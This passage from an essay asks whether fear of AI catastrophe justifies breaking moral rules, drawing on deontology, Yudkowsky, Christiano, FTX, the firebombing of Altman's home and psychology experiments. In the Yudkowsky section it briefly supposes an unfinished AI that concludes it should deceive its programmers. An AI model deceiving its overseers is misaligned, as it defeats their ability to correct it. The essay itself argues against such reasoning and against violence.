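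### Where the threshold lies

A deontologist can reply that the rules hold whatever happens. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", but that principle is less appealing to someone who expects the world to end soon.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes a compromise that many deontologists prefer. Threshold deontologists follow a moral rule until the results of following it would be bad enough, and then they let the results decide. They might refuse to torture an innocent person to save two others but agree to do it to save a thousand. In the simple version, the same fixed level of disaster justifies breaking any rule. In the sliding-scale version, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so much less is needed to justify a lie than a killing. Some apply the same idea to personal freedoms. The engineer may normally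 live where she likes, but she could lose that freedom if enough depended on her living somewhere else.

Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, describes the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's worry that thresholds are arbitrary, and that deontologists add them only to escape devastating counterexamples. Nobody has explained why torture should become permissible at 1,000 lives rather than at 900 or 2,000. Thresholds also have odd effects. Suppose torture is permissible only if it saves at least 1,000 lives, and 999 people are in danger whom torture would save. Torture is forbidden, so they will all die. But if someone puts one more person in danger, torture becomes permissible and all 1,000 survive, so it seems that somebody should endanger another person.

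Vagueness alone isn't a decisive objection. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, yet some men clearly are. Similarly, torture clearly isn't justified to save two lives but plausibly is to save all of humanity.

Small probabilities cause more trouble. On Bostrom's conservative figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, an act that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion is worth 10,000 expected lives, well above a threshold of 1,000. The engineer could convince herself that almost anything she does at work, including telling a white lie in a meeting, changes the risk by that much. If she applied her threshold to expected lives, no rule would bind her. To keep any rules, a threshold deontologist has to require more, for instance that disaster is likely without the act and that the act is likely to prevent it.

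### Supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer proposed stricter conditions in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill and used it to judge Britain's decision to bomb German cities, which meant deliberately killing civilians. Walzer normally rules that out, but he makes an exception, with some hesitation, when a community faces a danger that is both imminent and catastrophic, meaning far worse than an ordinary defeat. Imminence alone isn't enough, since every army about to lose faces imminent danger, and neither is a horrifying danger that is still remote.

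Walzer thought that Britain might have met both conditions in 1940 and 1941, when a Nazi victory looked close and bombers were the only weapon with which Britain could seriously hurt Germany. Once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, there were other ways to win. But institutions that organize themselves around an exception find it hard to give it up, and Britain kept bombing cities until 1945. Most of the German civilians killed by the bombing died after the emergency had passed.

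It is unclear whether the danger from AI is imminent. The AI Futures Project thinks that AI may well outdo top experts before 2028, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI around 2050. Both dates are for capable AI, and a catastrophe might come later or never. People who expect capable AI soon can reply that imminence matters only because it shows when waiting any longer would be too late. A patient may need surgery long before a tumour would kill him, and the last chance to stop a dangerous AI may come well before anyone can see the danger. This is a reasonable amendment, but it gives up much of the protection that Walzer's condition provided, because almost any campaigner can claim that this year is the last chance, while in 1940 anyone could see that the German army had reached the Channel.

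Human extinction would be worse than anything Walzer had in mind, but its likelihood is in doubt. Britons in 1940 didn't have to guess whether Nazi rule would be monstrous, but the AI researchers in the survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite gave a median risk of only 5%. On that estimate, there is a 95% chance that a terrible act to prevent the catastrophe would be unnecessary. Someone who puts the risk at 90% will think the condition is met, but will have to explain why most researchers are wrong.

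Walzer also limited his exception to political communities and the leaders who act for them. He denied that private people may attack the innocent, even to save their own lives. This difference matters for AI because governments can regulate or close AI companies without breaking any moral rule. If AI is a supreme emergency, states might be justified in taking drastic action, but an engineer who forecasts disaster would not be.

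### Rules for people who make mistakes

Walzer and the threshold deontologists assume that people can recognise the exceptional case when it arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts this. He has warned about extinction from AI for longer than almost anyone, yet he argues strongly against breaking moral rules to prevent it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* (2008) defends rules against doing certain things "even if it's the right thing to do". He means that if you conclude that you should rob a bank for the greater good, you have probably made a mistake, because human minds, which he calls corrupted hardware, easily find noble reasons for selfish acts. Some acts are also "black-swan bets", which usually seem to work but sometimes go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered. He puts lying in this group,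 and self-deception even more so, since people who deceive themselves can't estimate the harm it might do them.

Yudkowsky compares this to an unfinished AI that concludes it should deceive its programmers. The programmers would want it to shut down at once, because faulty goals are a more likely explanation for that conclusion than a good reason to deceive them. They wouldn't want it to reconsider first, because the same faulty goals would guide its reasoning.

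Yudkowsky doubts that a careful person could allow for her own bias and then redo the calculation, because the same biased mind would be making the allowance. He has noticed that people who think they are smarter than their ethics nearly always argue for looser rules rather than stricter ones. Some of them urged him to lie about AI to win more supporters. He thought they had no idea of the risks, including the need to protect each lie from every method people have for finding out the truth.

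He doesn't claim that such rules bind in every situation. He tells the story of the Norwegian ferry himself and says he can't fault Haukelid. He also leaves it unclear which rules deserve this protection, and a cult could just as easily teach its members that they aren't clever enough to question the leader.

An invented example shows how often someone with excellent judgement could be wrong. Suppose people are tempted to break a serious rule for the greater good in 100,000 cases, and breaking it would help in only 100 of them. A person with excellent judgement recognises 95% of the good cases and wrongly approves only 5% of the bad ones. She therefore approves 95 good cases and 4,995 bad ones, so only about 1.9% of her 5,090 approvals are right. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for rare diseases.

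Even though she makes about 53 mistakes for every success, she still does better by acting every time she says "yes" if a success does more than about 53 times as much good as a mistake does harm. The ratio of good to harm is unlikely to be that high if she is robbing banks to pay for a clinic, but it could be in the millions if she is preventing extinction. The false-alarm argument for keeping the rule therefore seems to fail when the stakes are highest.

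A defender of the rules can rescue the argument by pointing out that mistakes may also make the catastrophe more likely. Suppose each success lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, while each mistake raises it by one in ten million, perhaps because the scandal discredits everyone who works on safety. The 95 successes lower the risk by 95 in a million, but the 4,995 mistakes raise it by about 500 in a million. Counting more future people doesn't help her case, because it increases the expected benefit and the expected harm in the same proportion. Acting on her judgement makes things worse overall if each mistake raises the risk by even a fiftieth of the amount that each success lowers it. That seems plausible for fraud and violence, although nobody has measured it.

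Better judgement would change the result. If a person wrongly approved only 1 in 10,000 bad cases, she would make about ten mistakes for every 95 successes and be right about nine times out of ten. But people face few such decisions and seldom learn what would have happened otherwise, so someone who feels sure her judgement is this good has little evidence for it.

A defender of ordinary moral rules can also say that a rule binds even when breaking it would help. The person who is robbed or lied to has a complaint that a sum of harms and benefits leaves out. A deontologist would give this reason first, and it doesn't depend on how often people wrongly conclude that breaking a rule is justified.

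### Dying with dignity

Yudkowsky had become far more pessimistic by 1 April 2022, when he published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. The date and title were partly a joke, but he sincerely thought humanity would almost certainly fail to make advanced AI safe. He proposed that people aim to help humanity die with more dignity.

He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, in a passage reprinted in Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. On a logarithmic scale, doubling the odds counts the same wherever they start, so going from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 is as big a step as going from 1:10 to 2:10. That gives people who think the situation is nearly hopeless something worthwhile to do. According to *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, the aim was to stop such people from giving up and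 lying in bed all day or spending their technology salaries on short-term pleasures.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's post argued that it was worth breaking moral rules for even a one-in-100,000 chance of success. Yudkowsky had written in the post that he was fairly safe to be around while the world was ending, because he would do something extreme and unethical only if it would really save the world, and he thought no such act would. When a reader suggested using propaganda and worse to gain a few years, he asked whether the plan was to do the bad thing when everybody would almost certainly die even if it worked. He thought that if humanity does survive, it will probably be because trustworthy people were paying attention when an unexpected opportunity came, and that rule-breakers would have damaged those people's reputations.

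*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* calls Yudkowsky's phrase "death with dignity" depressing and demotivating, and suggests "play to your outs" instead. In card games, a losing player's outs are the cards that could still save her, and playing to them means playing as though one will come. This may be better for morale, but it is risky advice for someone considering a crime. A person who assumes that everything depends on one unlikely event will do almost anything to prepare for it. Yudkowsky similarly warned that people who make one optimistic assumption after another to keep their plan workable end up planning for a world that doesn't exist.

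### What if everyone knew?

Another defence of the rules starts from consequentialism. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, judged actions purely by their consequences when he wrote *Integrity for consequentialists* (Christiano, 2016), but he made one change to the usual calculation. When considering an option, he pretends that choosing it causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who chooses it.

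This would give the engineer a strong further reason to keep her promise. If her father had known last year that she would break it for a good enough job, he might have sold the house and moved somewhere with carers. She has to count that loss even though he didn't know. Christiano argues that this imaginary influence is close to the real one, because people judge us by our record, reputation, manner and the behaviour of people like us, most of which reflect what we would do.

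Christiano argues that this gives her a reason to behave well even when she is unlikely to be caught, because people draw stronger conclusions from misconduct that was hard to detect. If Alice has a 5% chance of noticing that Bob cheats instead of a 50% chance, she may lower her opinion of him by ten times as much when she does notice, so the expected damage to his reputation could be about the same.

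The engineer learns more about her application from this method than from the earlier sum. If recruiters knew that people who worry about AI lie when they think the stakes justify it, they would distrust those applicants. The problem would get worse after they hired her. Much of a safety researcher's value depends on people believing her when she says a model is dangerous, and she is most likely to say it when the stakes are highest. If people know she lies in such cases, they have little reason to trust her warnings. So dishonesty can do more harm as the stakes rise.

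Christiano's integrity allows exceptions, however. He says that he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question gave away a secret, and that he treats breaking a promise as one downside to weigh against others. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* argues that this may not earn enough trust. We trust a friend who hates lying more than we trust one who avoids it to protect his reputation, because the second friend might lie if he had enough to gain. On this view, consequentialists would get better results by becoming people who don't make that calculation at all. Christiano wrote about six years later that he had become more sympathetic to moral norms in their own right, and that his earlier attempts to justify them all by their consequences had involved some motivated reasoning.

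In *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander looks for a general test and runs into a version of the threshold problem. His best attempt is that you shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so badly that following it means losing to opponents who don't. Ukraine may therefore keep an army, even though the world would be better without armies. But he may not exaggerate on his blog to raise money for a good charity, because other bloggers' exaggerations don't make him lose if he stays honest. He then asks what to say if honesty lost him 10% of his donations or votes. He thinks 10% isn't enough to justify lying, but he can't name a number that would be, and he isn't sure there is one.

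### The collapse of FTX

Effective altruists had a real case to argue about in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use customers' deposits. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison in 2024. He had been the best-known example of "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate the money. FTX's Future Fund had paid for work on AI safety and other long-term risks.

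Leading effective altruists quickly condemned the fraud, and the Future Fund's team resigned. MacAskill, who had introduced Bankman-Fried to earning to give and had advised the fund, wrote that anyone who committed fraud had abandoned the movement's principles. He pointed to earlier warnings against doing harm for the greater good, in his own books and in other people's writing, including Holden Karnofsky's essay *EA is about maximizing, and maximization is perilous*, published two months before the collapse. Karnofsky argued that trying to maximise anything is dangerous, and that effective altruists mostly avoided the danger because they were moderate people, not because their core ideas protected them. Critics could fairly ask why a movement that had published such warnings had made Bankman-Fried its star.

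Some evidence suggests that the reasoning contributed to the fraud. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" fit into that view. He had also told the economist Tyler Cowen in an interview that he would repeatedly accept a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it.

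There is also evidence against the view that utilitarianism led Bankman-Fried to commit fraud. Days after the bankruptcy, a Vox journalist asked him in private messages whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front, and he agreed that a lot of it had. Much of the money went to Alameda's debts, luxury property and political donations, and people without any such philosophy have committed similar frauds to hide losses. In 2024 MacAskill said he doubted that a careful calculation lay behind the crime, and cited Eugene Soltes's research, which found that white-collar criminals seldom weigh costs and benefits before they act. The court heard testimony that Bankman-Fried had rejected the rules against fraud, but the trial couldn't establish that he would have been honest if he had never read any utilitarians.

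Whatever his motives, the fraud hurt the causes he claimed to serve. The Future Fund closed, people who had planned their work around its grants lost them, and Effective Ventures, a charity at the centre of the movement, later paid about $27 million to the bankruptcy estate. Someone who assumes that a mistake harms only the people she cheats overlooks losses like these.

### Violence against AI developers

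Violence is the hardest test for people who predict extinction and also defend ordinary rules. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Security staff put out the fire, and police arrested a 20-year-old Texas man outside OpenAI's offices, which he had allegedly threatened to burn down. According to Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity*, prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and federal offences, and he was carrying a document that warned of extinction and called for the killing of AI executives and investors. At the latest reported hearing, on 8 July, a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). New details about the man's mental health also emerged that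 day, so it would be rash to treat him simply as someone who acted on an argument about extinction.

Two days after the firebombing, someone in a car appeared to fire a shot at Altman's house. Police arrested two people, but Thubron gives no motive. In November 2025, according to WIRED, OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of a threat it linked to someone formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI.

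The accused man joined the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, about two years before the attack. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes an essay he published online praising a "Warrior" willing to kill for his ideas. PauseAI said that he had posted 34 messages, one of which led to a warning from its moderators, and that he had no other role. It condemned the attack and said that violence against anyone goes against everything it stands for. It also warned that people with real fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to be heard. Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026) reports that Altman linked the attack to public anxiety about AI and wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

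Some critics say that people who predict extinction can't consistently condemn such attacks. Most of us would accept force against a man about to set off a bomb in a crowded stadium. If you say that a few companies are about to kill 8 billion people, the critics argue, you should accept force against them too, unless you don't really believe it. Opponents of AI safety use this argument to argue that the fears are insincere or dangerous, but a frightened person might take it as a reason to attack.

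The usual reply is that violence wouldn't work. The man at the stadium has the only bomb, so stopping him saves the crowd. But several companies and governments are developing advanced AI, thousands of people know how to do it, and a company can replace its chief executive within days. Attacks would also win sympathy for the companies, make them more secretive and discredit the people trying to pass laws. A person can think the danger is enormous and still see that an attack would increase it. This reply is probably correct, but it depends on the facts of each case, so someone will always think he has found an attack that would work.

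Scott Alexander argues that a stable rule against assassination has to bind everyone, including people who correctly predict that a killing would save lives. Bad leaders can cause many thousands of deaths, so killing one might sometimes save lives. But for any leader, there is some gun owner who thinks so, and if each of them acted on his own judgement, a country would collapse or turn into a police state. Most would-be assassins are wrong about what would follow. A few may be right, but far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than are, and even the real ones can't show that they are different. When many people separately consider the same drastic act, the most overconfident of them is also likely to go first, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

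Critics often cite Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME essay, in which he called for an international ban on training the most powerful AI systems and said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They ask how he can accept that and still object to a firebomb. His defenders answer that he proposed a treaty that governments would announce in advance and enforce, so anyone could avoid the strike by obeying it. All laws ultimately rest on the threat of force, and we don't usually think that someone who supports a law against fraud must also support assaulting bankers. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't make the airstrike wise. A strike on another country's data centre could start a war, and the people who work there may be no more to blame than Altman's neighbours.

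The rule against killing also protects AI developers for their own sake. A surgeon whose five patients will die without transplants could save them all by killing one healthy visitor for his organs. She refuses, and nobody concludes that she doubts her patients are dying. A threshold deontologist will object that 8 billion lives are far more than five, and may grant that killing one person would be permissible if it were certain to save everyone and nothing else could. No attacker has been in that position. The man who threw the firebomb could at most have killed one executive, and perhaps his family, and the company would have carried on without him.

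## Does a sense of urgency distort moral judgement?

The AI company wants the engineer's answer by Friday. Yudkowsky's rules are meant to protect her from noble-sounding reasons for doing what she wants, but she could also misjudge her situation because she has too little time. She might overlook an obligation to her father that she might see clearly if she had a month to think. Psychologists have tested whether being in a hurry changes how people treat others, most famously with trainee ministers.

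### The Good Samaritan experiment

In Jesus's parable, a priest and a Levite walk past a man whom robbers have left half dead, and a Samaritan, a religious outsider, stops to help. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) wondered whether the priest and the Levite were busier than the Samaritan. In December 1970, they asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk, either on the parable or on jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant then sent each student to the building next door to record it. He told some they would probably have to wait, told others to go right over, and told the rest they were already late.

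On the way, each student passed a man who was working for the researchers. He was slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, and he coughed twice and groaned. If a student offered help, the man said he had just taken a pill and would be fine after a rest.

The researchers excluded seven students, four of them for suspecting a trick. Of the remaining 40, 16 gave some help. Help came from 63% of those with time to spare, 45% of those told to go right over and 10% of those told they were late. These figures count anyone who walked on and then told someone indoors about the man as having helped, so they may overstate how many stopped.

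The kind of religious belief a student held didn't predict whether he helped. Having just prepared a talk on the parable made no statistically significant difference either, and several students stepped over the man on their way to give it. The evidence that the parable had no effect is weak, although this is the result people remember. Of the 19 students with the parable, 10 helped (53%), against 6 of the 21 others (29%). The psychologist Anthony Greenwald reanalysed the data in 1975 with Bayesian methods, which measure how far evidence should shift a belief, and concluded that they favoured an effect of the parable over no effect. According to the forum post *Good Samaritans in experiments*, the difference in helping is large, but the study was too small to confirm it or rule it out. A rough 95% confidence interval for the parable's effect runs from 6 percentage points less helping to 54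 points more.

The result for hurry is stronger, since it was statistically significant in each of the main analyses, but it also depends on very few people. Five of the 8 students with time to spare helped, as did 10 of the 22 in the middle group, which a mistake in the random assignment had made too large, and 1 of the 10 who were late. If one more late student had helped, the 10% would have been 20%, and a true rate as high as about 45% could still produce a single helper in ten. Hurry probably reduced helping in that alley, but the groups were too small to show by how much.

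The interviews afterwards suggest two explanations. Almost all the hurried students said the man might have needed help, but many hadn't realised this as they passed him. Others had noticed, and arrived looking anxious. They were hurrying because the experimenter was relying on them, so they had to let down either the experimenter or the man. Darley and Batson write that "conflict, rather than callousness" can explain why they didn't stop.

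The engineer could fail her father in two ways. She might rush a phone call and not hear that he has fallen again. Or she might hear it and feel torn, because she believes many other people are relying on her to get to the AI company quickly.

### Sharing and cheating against the clock

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people shared more when they had little time to decide. If hurry made people behave worse in general, they would share less and cheat more. In the experimenters' game, four strangers each receive some money and choose how much to put into a common pool, which the experimenters increase and divide equally. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping the money. Players who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than players who had to wait. Rand's explanation, the social heuristics hypothesis,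 is that cooperation becomes a habit because it usually benefits people in daily life, and that only people with time to think realise they can get away with selfishness in an anonymous game.

The *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 new runs of the experiment, using methods fixed in advance. In the original data, hurried players contributed 8.6 percentage points more than other players. In the new runs they contributed 0.37 points less, practically no difference. When the researchers counted only players who had kept to the time limits, hurried players again contributed more, by about 10 points. But two-thirds of the hurried players had missed their deadline, and those who met it may have been more generous to begin with. Leaving out those who missed it therefore undoes the random assignment that made the comparison fair.

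Researchers still disagree. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) tried to fix the missed deadlines and did find more cooperation under time pressure. It describes this as the first such result in a game of this kind from outside Rand's original group. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016) put the time limit on the instruction page, so players couldn't think the problem over before the clock started, and cooperation fell. *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, 2020), a later meta-analysis, pooled 82 experiments with more than 29,000 participants. No clear effect remained after it excluded six experiments that had told people to rely on their emotions, and it concludes that compelling evidence for the hypothesis is lacking.

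Research on honesty has followed a similar course. Shaul Shalvi and his colleagues had people roll a die under a cup and report the number for money. Nobody could tell whether a particular person lied, but people reported high numbers more often than chance would predict, especially when they had to answer quickly. Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2013) argued in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)* that honesty is the quicker response. Shalvi and his colleagues replied in *Honesty requires time* that time pressure increases lying "in tempting situations". In 2020, two preregistered attempts to repeat one of Shalvi's experiments failed to find this effect.

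In *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 764 people in China, who rolled dice on their phones and earned one yuan for each point they reported. About 27% cheated when they had 13 seconds to finish and 25% when they had no time limit, which was not a significant difference. However, people without a time limit took only 14 seconds on average, compared with 10 for the hurried group, so we can learn little from the study about the difference between rushing a decision and sleeping on it.

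Time pressure may even make people more likely to keep to moral rules. *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* (2026) cites research in which people given little time to respond to imaginary dilemmas were less willing to harm one person to benefit many. A common explanation is that refusing is the immediate emotional response, while weighing the numbers takes longer. If that is right, the engineer is less likely to talk herself into lying to the recruiter if she has ten seconds to decide than if she has a long weekend.

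The findings conflict. Hurry seems to have reduced helping in one small experiment, but it has no reliable effect on sharing money or on cheating, possibly because players of these games read about the choice, and usually the people it affects, on a screen, whereas the seminary students had to notice the man for themselves. Hurry may do most of its harm by making people miss things. *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion on young children's helping* (2025) also calls the findings on adults contradictory, but it mentions one study in which people under time pressure became more selfish because they avoided information.

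### Does a belief about the next five years work the same way?

Laboratory deadlines last seconds or minutes, but the engineer expects transformative AI within five years, so she has time to sleep on a decision, ask a friend and change her mind. If the students passed the man because they didn't take in what they saw, she has many chances to correct the same mistake. But years of urgency could have effects that no short experiment would detect. She might visit her father less each year, or stop seeing friends who think her forecast is wrong. No experiment has randomly assigned people to believe that the world will soon change and then measured how they treat their parents.

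Studies of how people think about their time are slightly more relevant. *Nonzero-Sum Time Perception Is Associated with Greater Willingness to Help* (2025) found that people offered more time to a friend or colleague when they didn't see time spent helping as time lost to themselves. Recalling an occasion when they had felt this way also made people more willing to help. Someone who thinks of every free hour as an hour taken from preventing a catastrophe would presumably be less willing. However, these studies measured what people said they would do, and none was about a catastrophe.

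There is also evidence that expecting a large change can draw people closer to their families. Helene Fung, Laura Carstensen and Amy Lutz (1999) studied Hong Kong around the time Britain handed it to China in 1997. In the months before the handover, younger residents became more inclined to spend free time with people they were close to rather than with new acquaintances, as older people tend to do anyway. The preference faded afterwards. A public deadline that people see coming for years may therefore affect them differently from being hurried by an assistant, as in the seminary experiment. That experiment gives the engineer good reason to check what she might be overlooking, but it is poor evidence that her belief about AI has corrupted her judgement.

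### The unilateralist's curse

Even if urgency didn't distort anyone's judgement, a group of people who felt free to act alone could still do badly. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

Suppose five researchers each discover the same way to strip the safeguards from a widely used AI model. Any of them could publish it as a warning, and all five want to do what is best for everyone. Suppose publishing would do more harm than good, but each researcher has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking the opposite. If they judge independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes. With twenty researchers, the chance that at least one publishes would be 88%.

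Suppose several careful people, each right nine times out of ten, could each decide to publish the same piece of research. The decision falls to whoever has the most favourable view of publishing, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. Economists know a similar problem from auctions, where the highest bidder for an oil field has often overestimated how much oil it holds.

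A sense of urgency could make this worse. If it raised each researcher's chance of error from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of the five publishes would rise from 41% to 67%. The simplest remedy that Bostrom and his co-authors propose is for researchers to consult one another first, and urgency also gives them a reason not to do so. Researchers who compare notes may discover that one of them knows about a danger the others have missed.

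If the five researchers can't talk to each other, each can still correct for the curse on her own. Before publishing, a researcher should consider that others have probably made the same discovery and kept quiet, and that she may be the one who has misjudged it. To bring the group's chance of a mistake back down to 10%, each of the five would have to cut her own to about 2%. They could also leave the decision to an institution such as a regulator, or to a vote, in which a majority of the five would wrongly approve publication less than 1% of the time. "The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a general principle of conformity, under which people in such situations should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often.

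The principle also covers people who can block something alone. If all five had to agree before a useful warning went out, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there would be a 41% chance that somebody stopped it. Requiring everyone to agree therefore replaces the risk that one person wrongly acts with the risk that one person wrongly blocks action.

These sums also depend on people making their mistakes independently. If all five researchers rely on the same faulty report, they will probably all be wrong, and a vote will only make them more confident. People who worry about AI often read the same few authors, so agreement among five of them may be little better as evidence than one person's opinion.

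Deferring to the group is sometimes a mistake. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley, who later co-wrote the seminary study, had students fill in questionnaires while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% did when two people secretly working for the researchers sat with them and ignored it. The students seem to have taken the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A researcher whose colleagues say nothing about a danger should find out whether they have examined it or are waiting for someone else to speak.

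Bostrom and his co-authors similarly doubt that the world would have been better off if everyone had followed their principle, because dissidents began much of what we now call progress against the wishes of most people around them. The principle is most useful when the other people involved have the same information, have formed a judgement and could act themselves.

The engineer would be in this position if she found a dangerous method at work and could post it online that evening. She isn't in it when she decides whether to take the job, because twenty people with the same offer can each choose differently without deciding for the rest. AI companies may be in this position too. If five of them can each release a system that would endanger everyone, the company most optimistic about its own safety tests will tend to decide for all the others.

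### A century of decisions in ten years

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the whole world might soon have too little time to think. They expect that if AI takes over most research, it could produce a century's worth of technological progress in about ten years, but human reasoning and institutions would not speed up to match.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes what would have happened if the last century had run ten times faster. The Manhattan Project would have started only about three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in 1962, would have lasted little more than a day instead of thirteen. President Kennedy and his advisers deliberated in private for nearly a week before he announced a naval blockade, and on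 the first day many of them had favoured bombing the missile sites. His brother Robert, who took part, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have done something much riskier. Kennedy and his advisers also didn't know that the Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

The comparison is limited because some of the thirteen days passed while ships crossed the Atlantic and the two leaders exchanged letters, and better technology wouldn't necessarily have made either leader decide sooner. The stronger version of the worry is that crises would come more often. If ten years' worth arrived in one year, the same officials would have a tenth of the time for each, even if no single crisis ran faster. This would matter most for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as who controls the first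 superintelligent systems.

AI might also help people deliberate, for example by checking a treaty overnight or finding the weak point in a general's plan. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope it will, but they argue that some decisions will come before AI advice is good enough, so people should prepare for those now. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to spread, people will have time to deliberate, and the greater danger is that they will make rash decisions because they expect to be rushed.

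Delay can harm people too. When white clergymen urged Martin Luther King to be patient in 1963, he replied from a jail in Birmingham, Alabama, that "This 'Wait' has almost always meant 'Never.'" Black Americans had to go on living under segregation while they waited, and the people who advised patience mostly did not. Delay can also do harm in medicine. Moderna settled the design of its covid vaccine in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. More than 1.5 million people died of covid in between, and an earlier rollout would have saved some of them. But nobody knew in January that the vaccine was safe and effective, and many people would have refused an untested one. The manufacturers saved time in other ways, such as by producing doses before the trials had finished.

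Similarly, the engineer can deliberate without stopping everything else. A recruiter set the Friday deadline, and no forecast of transformative AI is precise enough for two more weeks to matter much. She can ask for the extra time and spend a weekend with her father, when she'll notice more about how he is doing than she would on the phone. If she takes until spring to decide, he will have spent the winter alone in a house where he keeps falling, so she should at least arrange for somebody to look in on him in the meantime.

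## Does ordinary good conduct matter more when change is fast?

While the engineer makes up her mind, she can still tell the recruiter the truth about her experience, turn up when she said she would and be patient with her father on the phone. These are examples of ordinary ethics, the widely shared rules and virtues of daily life, such as honesty, kindness, keeping promises and not harming others. Some people think ordinary ethics matters more when the world is changing fast, though someone who expects transformative AI within five years might find it trivial next to the future of the world. There are four main arguments that it matters more, and they don't all apply to the same people.

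### If nobody can predict the far effects

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit who raids a village in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, and kills everyone except a pregnant woman, whom he spares on a whim. She is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If we judge acts by all their results, sparing her may have been the worst thing the bandit ever did, though he couldn't have known it.

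Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for the problem that we have no good reason to think an act's unforeseeable long-run effects will be good rather than bad. Lenman used it to argue against consequentialism, but it may also be a reason to be honest and kind, because we at least know what that does for the people around us.

Greaves (2016) shows in *Cluelessness* that the problem arises even for trivial acts. Suppose she stops on her way home to help an old lady across the road. Both of them then run a little late for the rest of the day and slightly delay other people, some of whom will conceive a child that night. A delay of a few seconds is enough for a different sperm to fertilise the egg. By stopping to help, Greaves therefore changes who will exist, and everything those people do is partly a result of her stopping.

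Greaves argues that such effects neither fade with time nor cancel each other out. The number of people affected grows with each generation, and the sum of many random effects is usually far from zero. If helping the old lady had a million later effects, each as large as the help itself and equally likely to be good or bad, the net effect would on average be about 800 times as large as the help, and just as likely to be bad as good.

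We can still choose sensibly. Greaves has no more reason to think that helping will lead to a tyrant and walking on to a great doctor than to think the reverse. If she gives the two possibilities equal probability, they cancel out when she calculates expected value, though the actual consequences don't, and only the foreseeable benefit to the old lady is left. She calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

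Greaves's solution assumes that we should give two possibilities equal probability when we have no more evidence for one than for the other. That principle gives conflicting answers when the possibilities can be divided in more than one way. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, you could divide the possibilities into red and not red, and give red a probability of one half. Or you could list ten colours and give red one tenth. She thinks the principle is safe enough in cases like the old lady's, but *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

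Complex cluelessness arises when we have some reasons to expect an act's distant effects to be better than the alternative's, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves discusses the example of donating to a charity that distributes bednets. Saving children from malaria may change the size of later generations, and there are serious arguments both that this would help a poor country and that it would hurt one. We can't treat the question like a coin toss, because we have evidence on both sides.

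If the engineer takes the job, she might make the company's models safer, but she might also help it train more powerful models sooner and so push its rivals to hurry. A defender of ordinary ethics would tell her to rely on what she can foresee and keep her promise. One objection is that the distant effects of kindness are just as unknown, as they were when Lenman's bandit acted kindly. If the engineer moves home, her place at the company might go to someone more reckless or someone better.

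This objection is correct, but it doesn't make the two options equally well supported. The engineer has good reasons to move home whatever happens in the far future, because her father needs help now and she gave him her word. Her main reason for taking the job depends on its effect on the far future. If she can't tell whether that effect would be good or bad, her case for breaking the promise is much weaker, although the promise itself is no more important than before.

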